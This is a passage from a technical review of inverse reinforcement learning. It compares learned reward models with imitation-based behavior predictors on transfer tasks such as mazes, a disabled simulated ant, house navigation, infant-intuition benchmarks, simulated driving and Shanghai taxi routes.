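$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. In a maze, a step to the left may be good only because it leads around a wall. Such a step gets a high $f$ because the next state is worth more than the current one, and $h$ can store those values. Because $g$ depends only on the current state, it cannot reward the step itself. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic, its dynamics meet the technical condition from the previous section, and the true reward depends only on the state, then the optimal $g$ is the true reward and the optimal $h$ is the value of each state, both up to a constant. After training, they discard $h$ and reuse $g$.

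They first tested this in random environments with 16 states, only one of which carried a reward. AIRL recovered that reward, and a policy trained on it performed optimally under new random transitions. When $g$ could depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random actions.

### A moved wall and an ant with disabled legs

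The two larger tests in the 2017 paper became the standard ones. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. This apparent change of layout is formally a change of dynamics, because the goal stays where it was and a move that used to succeed now runs into a wall. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs.

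The imitating policy came from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which also trains a policy against a discriminator but leaves no reusable reward. GAIL counts as a behavior predictor here, although it learns partly by trial and error in the training environment. In the new maze, GAIL's policy had a return of −29.9. A policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward reached −8.8, close to the −8.5 of a policy trained on the true reward. On the disabled ant, GAIL's policy failed to move forward and scored −58.8. The policy retrained on AIRL's reward turned the ant to face its direction of travel and crawled on the hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 of a policy trained on the true reward.

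The restriction to states was essential. When AIRL's reward could also depend on actions, the returns were −31.2 in the maze and −41.4 on the ant, about as bad as GAIL's. But the restriction hurt performance in tasks that stayed the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, against 1,643 for GAIL. The kind of reward that won after a change could therefore lose to imitation when nothing changed, which is the closest the study comes to a reversal.

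Other groups repeated the tests with new methods. *OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) kept AIRL's discriminator but trained it on stored past experience, so the robot needed less practice. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ML-IRL, which has no discriminator and alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and changing the reward to make the demonstrator's actions more likely. Both groups also tested f-IRL, a 2020 method that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. The ants differ between studies, so the returns below are comparable only within a column.

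| What carried over | Maze, 2017 | Maze, 2021 | Ant, 2017 | Ant, 2021 | Ant, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy (the better of two in 2021) | −29.9 | −32.1 | −58.8 | −39.4 | |
| AIRL reward | −8.8 | −44.4 | 130.3 | −9.1 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL reward | | −120.0 | | 463.1 | 156.5 |
| IQ-Learn reward | | | | | −1.0 |
| OPIRL (2021) or ML-IRL (2022) reward | | −14.4 | | 621.9 | 187.7 |
| True reward | −8.5 | −8.4 | 315.5 | 729.9 | 320.2 |

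The imitating policies failed in every test, but the results for learned rewards varied much more. In the 2021 maze, AIRL's reward did worse than the imitating policies and f-IRL's did worse still, although f-IRL worked well on the ant. AIRL's 2021 result is probably due more to its failing to learn than to its reward failing to transfer. On the ordinary ant, AIRL scored 22 even with 16 demonstrations, compared with the demonstrator's 4,875, and Hoshino and colleagues attribute this to a lack of practice in the environment. Zeng and colleagues could not get AIRL to work on the standard tasks either. Their figure for its reward on the disabled ant is identical to the one from 2017, so it is probably a copy of the old result, not a second success.

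Given a single demonstration on the ordinary ant, IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, scored 4,363, close to ML-IRL's 4,675, but its reward was useless on the disabled ant. IQ-Learn learns a *Q-function*, which gives the value of taking an action now and acting well afterwards, and then derives a reward from it. The value of what comes afterwards depends on the training dynamics, and Zeng and colleagues argue that an imprecise Q-function leaves some of that dependence in the reward. A good fit to the original behavior therefore doesn't show that a reward will transfer.

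In a second transfer test, Zeng and colleagues ran each IRL method directly on the disabled ant, using demonstrations from the healthy one. ML-IRL did somewhat better this way (221.5), while AIRL (−5.4) and IQ-Learn (−11.8) failed.

In these studies, IRL often beat cloning even before anything changed. With one demonstration of Hopper, a one-legged robot, cloning scored 20 and the state-only version of ML-IRL scored 3,090. Cloning's low scores were mainly sampling error, caused by too little data. When Hoshino and colleagues used 1, 4 and 16 demonstrations of Half-Cheetah, cloning's return rose from −235 to 3,276 to 7,188, nearly level with OPIRL's 7,264. The failure after a change of body or maze is extrapolation error, and there is no reason to expect more demonstrations from the same environment to remove it. The better imitators in the 2021 study had matched the demonstrator on most of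 the original tasks but still failed after the change.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) learns a reward for a simulated lunar landing in still air, then adds random wind and retrains a policy on that reward. The new policy generally lands well, with some failures. In 2026, Villin and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the training environments. It first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then collects more under whichever dynamics would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward. This substantially lowers the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward.

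### Following instructions in unfamiliar houses

The ant's goal is to run forward, which leaves little to infer. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara et al., 2019) uses a harder task, in which the goal is a written command such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move the pan to the living room". The dataset has 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with ten demonstrations for each training task. A neural network takes the command and a panoramic view from the agent's position and outputs a reward. Because the reward depends on what the agent sees and not on its coordinates, the same network can be applied in any house.

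The researchers computed the best policy for each reward exactly, using a full map of the house. They did the same for GAIL, treating its discriminator as if it were a reward. Their cloning baseline had an unusual advantage, since it trained on the demonstrator's exact action probabilities instead of on sampled actions. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
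|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| IRL with exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

GAIL and IRL tied in training, but IRL did better in new houses. On the simpler navigation tasks alone, GAIL led by 73.5% to 69.7% in training and by 50.4% to 47.8% on new tasks in the same houses, but trailed by 35.4% to 39.4% in new houses. Both methods planned with a full map, so planning cannot explain the difference. The likelier explanation is that GAIL's discriminator is specific to the training situations and was never meant to serve as a reward.

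Cloning lost everywhere, so it shows no reversal. It could not fit even the training tasks, although its network was nearly the same as the one that computed the reward. A cloned policy has to use a view of the current room to work out the way to a fruit bowl that may be three rooms away, while a reward network only has to recognize the bowl. The planner gets the route from the map, so part of IRL's lead over cloning comes from having a map.

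Another test replaced the exact planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. With the rewards learned by IRL, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, slightly below cloning, and extra guidance computed from the map raised it only to 14.9%. With the reward fitted to the true one, success fell from 65.7% to 9.2%, but the guidance brought it back to 57.5%. Much of the problem was therefore the search, since an agent that acts at random almost never reaches the goal. The IRL rewards also contained small spurious bumps, which do no harm to an exact planner but can mislead an agent that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

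### Rewards that overfit the demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this weakness in *BC-IRL*. They argue that maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, learn to separate the demonstrator's behavior from everything else, and that the easiest way to do so is to give high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards elsewhere. In their simplest test, four demonstrations lead to a goal at the center of a plane. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward along the four paths, which gives an agent that starts between the arms of the X no information about where to go.

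BC-IRL instead evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It improves the policy slightly using the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and then adjusts the reward in a way that would have reduced that difference. Because the policy explores as it trains, the reward has to be informative away from the demonstrations too. On the same plane, the learned reward was shaped like a bowl around the goal. From new starting points, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL, though results for the last two varied enormously between runs.

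AIRL's reward still had nearly the right peak. With three times as much training, its policy also found the center and ended at 0.08. A planner that considers every state might have found it immediately. "Overfitting" here covers both a reward that is wrong away from the data and a reward that is hard to optimize. Only the first would necessarily worsen the predictions of a goal model with a good planner.

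A robot-arm task allows a comparison with cloning at several distances from the training data. The arm has to reach a target, and in the 100 demonstrations all targets lay in a cube with sides of 0.2 meters. The researchers then enlarged the cube to 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55 meters, so that about 51%, 13% and 5% of the test targets fell inside the original one. These are the success rates:

| Side of the target cube | BC-IRL reward, retrained | AIRL reward, retrained | Cloned policy |
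|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

AIRL's advantage over cloning is large at medium distance and disappears at the longest distance. With the training region excluded from the test, AIRL's reward fell slightly behind cloning at that distance, 0.34 against 0.39. A learned reward is fitted to limited data, so it can extrapolate as badly as a policy. This is a serious problem for the idea that goal models' advantage grows with distance from the training data. They may win only at distances where the learned reward still extrapolates well, and an analyst would have to check how far that is.

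### Which changes break a copied policy

The MAGICAL benchmark of Toyer and colleagues, the world of colored blocks described earlier, can also be used to compare cloning with GAIL. Both methods transfer a policy, so these scores show how copied behavior breaks down but don't test a reused reward. Each average covers all tasks to which the change applies.

| What changed | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
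| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter: small nudges to positions | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Dynamics: friction and motor strength | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Shape of the blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Color of the blocks | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Layout: all positions | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Count: number of blocks, with new shapes, colors and positions | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The mild change in dynamics did almost no harm, unlike the ant's lost legs. A subtle change in friction leaves the old actions roughly right, while a new layout requires different ones. Some policies repeated the demonstrated motion wherever the blocks were. Color is an exception, since in several tasks it doesn't affect the right behavior, yet policies froze or drove the wrong way when a block had a new color.

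The choice of camera mattered as much as the choice of learner. In the simplest task, where the robot drives into a marked region, GAIL scored 0.71 on new layouts with a camera that moves with the robot and 0.08 with a fixed camera over the whole field. Cloning scored 0.48 and 0.09, respectively. From the robot's own viewpoint, the rule "turn until the region is straight ahead, then drive" works in any layout without an explicit goal. A behavior predictor can thus transfer well if its description of the situation suits the change. An analyst comparing it with a goal model should try more than one description before attributing the difference to the goal.

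Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, a method related to IRL that learns weights on a set of features. It scored close to zero on all but one of the eight tasks, probably because its automatically learned features were poor. So the benchmark does not show whether a learned reward would still have worked after the changes in layout and object count that made the policies fail.

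### Returns are not predictions

Almost all of these studies measure what a policy achieves, in returns, distances or completed tasks. The predictive gap is based on how well a policy predicts actions, and a policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that two routes around a wall are equally short. The agent takes the left one 95% of the time, and a policy retrained on the correct reward takes the right one 95% of the time. Their returns are the same, but the policy's expected log loss at the fork is 2.85, against a minimum of 0.20. Conversely, a cloned policy that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 98% at every step has a log loss of only 0.02 per step. If a task takes 50 steps and any deviation makes it fail, that policy completes it only 36% of the time.

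The comparison also favors the reward because the retrained policy practices in the new environment and the copied one does not. In the first test by Szot and colleagues, the retrained policy practiced for five million steps. In the largest cube of their arm experiment, the policy that BC-IRL had learned alongside its reward succeeded in 48% of attempts without further training, while a new policy trained there on the same reward succeeded in 76%. For AIRL, practice did not help (38% without it and 34% with it). A negative gap obtained this way therefore measures the combined value of the reward and knowledge of the new environment.

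These experiments also barely test two of the five parts of the gap. In most of them, the demonstrator is a program trained to near-optimal performance on a reward that the IRL method can represent, at least approximately, so the true goal is rarely missing from the candidate set and the planner model is close to correct. The experiments do test whether training data single out the right reward among those that fit, and how badly a copied policy extrapolates. They give strong evidence that copied policies fail after a large change. Success in singling out the right reward depends on the method, the amount of practice and the distance from the demonstrations.

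A direct test would record an agent's actions in the changed environment and compute both models' log loss on them. Fu and colleagues in 2017, and later Zeng and colleagues, had already trained suitable agents on the true reward in the new maze or with the disabled legs, but they used them only to set a ceiling for the return. ML-IRL would be especially easy to score by log loss, since it learns its reward by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions.

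## Predicting simulated agents whose goals are known

Research on how infants understand other agents comes closer to such a test than robotics does. Psychologists and AI researchers animate simple figures, assign each figure a goal, and check whether a model predicts what the figure does in a new situation. They score the prediction itself, and because they chose the goals, they know whether the true goal is among the candidates in a goal model.

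### Which video is more surprising?

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 3,360 trials from short 3D animations. In each trial, one or more familiarization videos show a figure, such as a cone, moving past obstacles toward an object. A test video then shows the same figure, usually in a new setting. In the "expected" version it behaves consistently with the earlier videos, and in the "surprising" version it doesn't. There are four scenarios:

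- **Goal preferences:** the figure has chosen one of two objects, and the objects may then swap places.
- **Action efficiency:** an obstacle that forced a detour disappears, shrinks, moves aside or gets a door.
- **Unobserved constraints:** a screen hides part of a curved path, then falls to reveal whether an obstacle justified the curve.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs:** the figure has climbed a medium wall for one object but only a low wall for another, and now both objects are present.

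The test videos come in pairs, one expected and one surprising, and a model rates how surprising each video is. Its score is the share of pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating, so random ratings score 0.5. A single human observer scores about 0.91. Only the order within a pair matters, so a model gets full credit for a pair if its predicted path is 3 meters off in the expected video and 4 meters off in the surprising one. The difference between two models' scores still compares how well they anticipate behavior, but it is not a predictive gap in log loss.

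The goal model in this study is BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Rebuild the scene in a physics engine, using simple shapes.
2. Propose values for the unknowns, which are the reward of each object to the figure, how costly the figure finds it to exert force, and physical quantities such as friction.
3. For each proposal, let a planner search for the path with the highest reward minus cost.
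4. Weight each proposal by $e^{-\beta D}$, where $D$ is the distance between the planned path and the observed one and $\beta$ is 0.2.

If one proposal's path is off by 5 units and another's by 15, the first gets about 7.4 times the weight. BIPaCK first weights the proposals this way using all the training videos, then updates the weights using the familiarization videos of the figure in question. The surprise rating of a test video is the weighted average distance between the predicted paths and the path in the video.

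The competing model, ToMnet-G, is a neural network that compresses the familiarization videos into a list of numbers describing the figure. It combines these numbers with the opening state of the test video to predict the figure's path, and it is trained to reduce the squared error of that prediction. ToMnet-G is a behavior predictor that adapts to the individual figure, with no built-in planner, physics or rewards. In the main experiments, both models receive the exact positions and sizes of everything in the scene, so neither has to recognize objects from pixels.

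Each cell below gives the network's score first and the goal model's second.

| Scenario | All types seen | One type left out | Whole scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.71 / 0.98 |
| Action efficiency | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.95 |
| Unobserved constraints | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.87 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.92 |
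| Overall | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.94 |

The goal model has the higher overall score in every test, and its lead grows from 0.06 to 0.29 or 0.23 when the test contains something new. The winner changes only in the action-efficiency scenario, where the network leads by 0.98 to 0.97 on types it has trained on but trails by 0.66 to 0.97 on a type left out of training. The network's lead amounts to about two pairs if the 480 test pairs are spread evenly over the 13 trial types.

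A clearer reversal occurs within that scenario, in trials where a smaller wall replaces the original one. The network scores 0.95 to BIPaCK's 0.85 when it has trained on such trials, and 0.45 to BIPaCK's 0.80 when it hasn't. BIPaCK had the right kind of goal available, but it lost on the familiar trials because its badly estimated cost function led it to predict that the figure would walk around the wall when the figure jumped over it.

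### What the network had learned

In two of the four types of goal-preference trial, a harder obstacle always stands in front of the object that the figure likes less. The figure therefore moves away from the harder obstacle, which a model can predict without inferring any preference. ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on both types. On the other two, where the obstacles are equal and only the preference matters, it scored 0.57 and 0.67. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the obstacle as a cue instead of reasoning about effort and preferences. This weakness was present even on familiar trial types, but it is not visible in the scenario's average of 0.84.

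Shu and colleagues do not name a cue for action efficiency, but the scores suggest one. In most action-efficiency trials, the efficient path is close to a straight line because the obstacle has gone, stands to one side or has a door. In one type, a wall is in the way and the surprising video shows the figure passing through it. When they left this type out of training, the network scored 0.05, meaning that in 95% of pairs it rated a figure that went through a wall as less surprising than one that didn't. A network that had learned too little would score near 0.5. The much lower score points to the network having learned a definite rule, probably "go straight to the object", and applied it where it no longer holds.

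Some of the network's decline comes from having less training data. In the cost-reward scenario, leaving out one of the two trial types lowered its score to 0.48, while leaving out the entire scenario lowered it only to 0.75. For tests that left out a trial type, the researchers trained a separate network on the rest of that scenario, which here was a single type. For tests that left out a scenario, they trained one network on all three other scenarios. The fall from 0.90 to 0.65 therefore combines the effect of a new type of trial with the effect of a smaller training set.

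Like the planners with maps, BIPaCK starts with more than a set of possible goals. It has a physics engine and assumes that figures pursue objects, while the network had to learn all of this from 1,920 training trials.

Shu and colleagues gave each figure a random preference, then moved it between preset waypoints with handwritten rules for walking, jumping and climbing, so the figures don't plan. BIPaCK assumes that they do, but it still predicts their movements well because the rules generate paths that look efficient. The test measures only the accuracy of these predictions, so the wrong assumption barely lowers BIPaCK's score.

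### A goal object or a goal location

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) used a single, harsher split. It trained three networks, two behavioral cloning models and one that predicted the next video frame, on simple tasks such as a figure traveling to a lone object or choosing between two objects right beside it. All three learned these tasks well. The test combined the skills, for example by having the figure choose between two objects some distance away.

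Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, later ran a goal model on the same test. From eight familiarization trials, it infers how likely the figure is to choose each object and how efficiently the figure moves. To allow for mistakes, it makes an action more probable the less total effort the route through it requires. The percentages of correctly ordered pairs include:

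| Test | Goal model | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient path against an equally long-lasting detour | 97.2 | 99.1 to 99.9 |
| Efficient path against the old path, now a detour | 94.9 | 92.8 to 99.2 |
| Preferred and other object swap places | 99.7 | 26.3 to 48.3 |
| Detour by an efficient or an always inefficient figure | 96.6 | 50.1 to 73.8 |
| Key needed because a barrier surrounds the object | 99.7 | 47.1 to 62.9 |

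The swap is an animated version of the earlier example with the red object on the left. During familiarization, the preferred object stays in roughly the same location. One of the cloning networks learned the location and scored 26.3%, well below chance. The other two networks mostly ignored the history and, in about 70% of trials, predicted that the figure would go to the closer object.

The networks have a small lead in the first row because they learned to predict short paths. That row is also a shifted split, since the barriers differ from those in training, but the short path is still the right prediction. In the last row, the figure has to fetch a key first, so heading directly for the object no longer works, and the networks fall to around chance.

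The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues converted three measures of surprise into a plausibility rating and tuned this conversion on synthetic trials, while Gandhi and colleagues used each network's largest prediction error. Better tuning might raise a network's score by a few points, but it would hardly help one that predicts the wrong object.

### A robot that merges in front of a simulated driver

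A goal model has an advantage when its planner resembles the program that moves the agents. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path to their destination, and an inverse planner assumes that they do. The paper therefore treats that planner's accuracy as an approximate upper limit for its neural networks. This accuracy doesn't show how well the planner would predict agents whose way of planning is unknown.

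In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) created the mismatch on purpose. A robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot gets the most reward by merging left in front of the human, who then slows down to make room. It makes less progress if it waits for the human to pass.

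The simulated driver plans five time steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of features: forward progress counts in its favor, while closeness to the robot's car, closeness to lane edges, harsh control movements and leaving the road count against it. The driver also knows the robot's plan in advance, which is a strong assumption. The researchers compared several ways for the robot to learn:

- The *goal-based* robot assumes exactly this kind of driver, estimates the weights by IRL, and plans its own route around the driver's predicted response.
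- The *black-box* robot plans in the same way but gets its predictions from a neural network trained on the driver's recorded actions.
- The *model-free* robot has no model of the driver and learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn reward.

The goal-based and black-box models were first trained on recordings of the human driving alone. With only this data, the goal-based robot merged in front of the human. Its model already included a penalty for getting close to other cars, so it predicted that the human would yield. The black-box network's predictions hardly depended on what the robot planned to do, and its robot let the human pass.

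More data did not necessarily help. When a robot drove near the human at constant speed, the human reacted only mildly, and the network failed to extrapolate from recordings of those reactions to a merge. Letting the black-box robot collect its own data also failed, because it never tried to merge and so never recorded how the human would respond. The black-box robot succeeded only after it also trained on data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based robot. The model-free robot performed far worse, even with several orders of magnitude more data.

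Next, the researchers changed the driver so that the goal-based robot's assumptions were wrong. Some changes affected the planner model. One driver had blind spots, another swerved whenever the robot turned slightly toward its lane, and a third planned only one step ahead. Other changes affected the reward. One driver tolerated cars beside it more than cars in its own lane, another had tighter limits on acceleration and turning, and a third disliked having a car in its blind spot. The robot's model had no feature for this last dislike, so that goal was strictly missing from the model. The researchers also tested a panicking driver, who braked hard when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one, who tried to stay in front of the robot.

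With little data, the goal-based robot did better against all these drivers. The black-box robot, now with data from favorable situations, caught up in most cases but never overtook it. Swamy and colleagues found a reason for this other than better predictions from the goal model, which was wrong about these drivers.

Both robots plan only a short distance ahead. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that merging in front of the aggressive driver loses a robot 2 points over the next few steps because the driver won't slow down, but gains it 10 points later. A robot that predicts the driver correctly expects to lose 2 points within its planning horizon, so it waits. The goal-based robot wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, so it expects no loss and merges. It ends up 8 points ahead because its wrong prediction offset its short horizon.

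In this case, better predictions went with lower reward. The same mismatch between predictions and returns complicated the robot transfer studies. Swamy and colleagues don't expect the coincidence to hold generally. With enough data from the right situations, they expect black-box models to overtake goal-based ones on average, and a wrong prediction could just as well make a short-sighted planner perform worse. An earlier version of their task, in which the robot had to get a slower driver ahead to move aside, had a different problem because nearly any wrong prediction led to the right plan.

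In the transfer test, both models were trained on the original driver and then used with the altered drivers. The goal-based robot tended to do better, but the rewards are again hard to interpret because three of the new drivers were slower than the original. That made merging easier, so the goal-based robot could earn more than before without predicting any better. The black-box predictions got worse because the new drivers produced situations unlike those in the training data. A new driver is a conditional shift, but it also causes a covariate shift because the robot and the driver keep changing each other's situation.

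The driver who dislikes cars in its blind spot behaved so much like the original that both robots maintained their performance. The rewards therefore did not reveal that the model lacked this driver's goal, even though it was the most clearly missing of the altered drivers' goals. Detecting the omission would have required scoring predictions in situations where a car enters the blind spot.

### Programs that transfer without a goal

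Someone who walks left until blocked and then right until blocked is easy to predict in any room, even if the walk serves no purpose. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), a predictor built around such routines.

ROTE gives a large language model a record of what an agent has done and asks it for short Python programs that would produce the same behavior. By default it collects 30 candidates. It then weights each program $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule:

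$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $h$ is the record of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$, and the prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. A program outputs one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ among the others, so that one mistake does not rule a program out. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a correct action gets 0.9 and any other gets 0.02. A program that matches 18 of 20 actions has a likelihood about 91,000 times that of a program that matches 15. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions according to their weights.

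Jha and colleagues tested this in a ten-by-ten grid with walls and colored blocks, using ten agents they had programmed. Most of the agents patrol or cycle by simple rules. Three use a search algorithm to find good paths, for instance to carry a green block to a corner. The researchers also asked people to act out the ten routines from descriptions. In Partnr, a household simulator, ROTE predicted which tool a language model agent would use next while doing chores such as tidying toys.

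The alternatives were a cloning network, a language model that predicts actions directly, and AutoToM, which represents inverse planning. These are the best accuracies, in percent, that each method reached with any of three language models:

| Behavior to predict | ROTE | Direct language model | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed agents, several steps ahead | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
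| People in the same grid, several steps ahead | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Household agent, next tool | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The last column assumes equal probabilities for the 6 actions in the grid and the 19 in the household. ROTE also beat cloning in all three settings, even in the grid, where the cloning network had trained on about 900 trajectories of the programmed agents and ROTE used only the current trajectory. Repetition explains only a little of ROTE's success. Across trajectories, its accuracy correlated at 0.30 with how often an agent returned to the same state and at 0.06 with how often it repeated an action.

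To test transfer, Jha and colleagues had ROTE observe a programmed agent for 20 steps, then moved the agent to a different grid and had ROTE predict the agent's next ten actions. ROTE reused its programs and their weights without updating them. Its accuracy fell, but it was still significantly more accurate than cloning, the direct language model and AutoToM.

This is weaker evidence against goal models than it seems, because AutoToM did little better than guessing with one language model and got no action right with the other two. Random choices would have done better than that, so the method presumably failed to return usable answers. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed mainly for questions about mental states, such as what a person in a story believes. A language model proposes a few possible goals and beliefs, then estimates how probable the observed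 actions would be under each of them. The method adds further mental variables, or earlier moments, if they make the answer sufficiently more certain. BIPaCK and the goal model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both compute paths, which AutoToM never does, so either would have been a stronger comparison in a grid with known rules.

Human observers are a better comparison. On average, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. It was more accurate for some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The human observers had watched three extra trajectories of each agent beforehand. This suggests that inferring a goal helps when the agent has one, at least compared with the programs that fairly small language models wrote in 2025.

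ROTE's success in new grids shows that its programs contain structure that carries over. For a patrolling agent, that structure is a rule for responding to walls. If an analyst's goal model included only blocks to reach as candidate goals, ROTE would predict this agent far better on both familiar and new grids. The analyst might then keep adding candidate goals, although the agent's program contains no goal. But a Python program can contain a goal. For example, a program that searches for the shortest path to a green block and follows it is a goal model written as code. A win for ROTE therefore doesn't show whether the agent has a goal.

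The two possibilities lead to different behavior in some grids. In an open grid, the rule "go left until blocked, then go right until blocked" produces the same walk as the goal "visit the left edge and the right edge in turn". If the researchers put a short wall in the middle of the agent's row, an agent with the rule turns back at the wall, while an agent with the goal walks around it.

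## Records of human travel: seen and unseen destinations and roads

Researchers who animate an agent know its goal because they chose it, but they can't look up the goal of a taxi driver in Shanghai. GPS records show where a trip ended and which roads the driver took, but not whether the driver wanted to save time, avoid left turns or stay on familiar streets. Researchers can still use these records to compare goal models and behavior predictors on real people, including on trips to destinations that were not in the training data.

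### One network trained in three ways

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, used six days of taxi records from a part of Shanghai with 712 road links (stretches of road between intersections). They kept only trips with a passenger, since those have a definite destination. They mainly compared three copies of one policy network. The network receives features of the current link and of every link the driver could turn into, and gives each turn a probability.

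The cloned copy learned from one recorded turn at a time. The other two, trained with GAIL and AIRL, practiced whole trips between randomly chosen starting points and destinations. AIRL is the goal model, but only during training. At test time, all three copies choose turn after turn until they reach the destination, and none plans with a learned reward.

Zhao and Liang also tested two traditional goal models from transport research. *Recursive logit* is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL and gives each turn a fixed, linear utility. *Path-size logit* chooses from a list of complete routes and corrects for routes that overlap.

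The table shows the edit distance between predicted and real routes. This is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one sequence of links into the other, divided by the length of the real route. Lower is better. A distance of 0.20 means about four changes on a route of 20 links.

| Model | Random split, one destination (150 training trips) | Random split, 664 destinations (4,900 trips) | New destinations (100 trips) | New destinations (1,000 trips) | New destinations (10,000 trips) |
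|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| GAIL | 0.104 | 0.229 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Cloning | 0.133 | 0.221 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.207 |
| Path-size logit | 0.211 | 0.287 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Recursive logit | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.358 | 0.357 | 0.351 |

Cloning never beats AIRL in this table or on the study's two other scores, which measure matching route segments and how often each route occurs. This counts against the view that direct predictors usually win on data like the training data. Whether the destinations are new also matters less than one might expect. Cloning trails AIRL by 0.021 on the random split with 664 destinations. At new destinations, it trails by 0.309 with 100 training trips but by only 0.013 with 10,000.

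Cloning does beat the traditional goal models, but at new destinations this depends on the amount of data. There it is much worse than both logit models after 100 trips and clearly better than both after 10,000. It also beats them on both random splits. An analyst who had only the logit models might take cloning's advantage as a sign of a missing goal, and for recursive logit that could be right. Zhao and Liang suggest that drivers' preferences change as they approach the destination, which a fixed utility for each turn can't express. Path-size logit, however, could have the right goal and still assign no probability to the route a driver took, which is a fault in the planner model. In one example, taxis used 12 different routes between the same two points, but the model included only the five shortest paths.

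When data are scarce, AIRL's lead over cloning comes largely from practice. GAIL, which practices in the same way, closes more than 80% of the gap between cloning and AIRL with 100 trips, but falls behind cloning with 10,000. AIRL beats GAIL by 0.015 to 0.055 in every column, so the form of its discriminator seems to help too, though less than practice does when there are few trips.

Two features of the study make AIRL's win less informative about goals. Edit distance scores whole routes, so it doesn't show which model would have the lower log loss per turn. AIRL's reward can also depend on the turn and the destination. This makes the set of candidate goals so broad that almost any way of driving could count as pursuing one of them. It also breaks a condition of Fu and colleagues' transfer guarantee, which requires the reward to depend only on the state.

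### A gap that came from memory

Goal models also did well on the held-out turns of the 25 taxi drivers, where the best table had a log loss of 0.319. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, scored several goal models on the same turns:

| Goal model | Accuracy | Log loss | Gap to the best table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction-by-junction rule, general road features | 88.8% | 0.319 | 0 |
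| Same rule, plus a cost for each road segment | 89.9% | 0.294 | −0.025 |
| Maximum-entropy formula, with a cost for each road segment | 91.0% | 0.240 | −0.079 |
| Junction-by-junction rule, segment costs and trip history | 91.9% | 0.226 | −0.093 |

Every row uses the same drivers and destinations. Changing only the features and the planner model moves the gap from zero to clearly negative.

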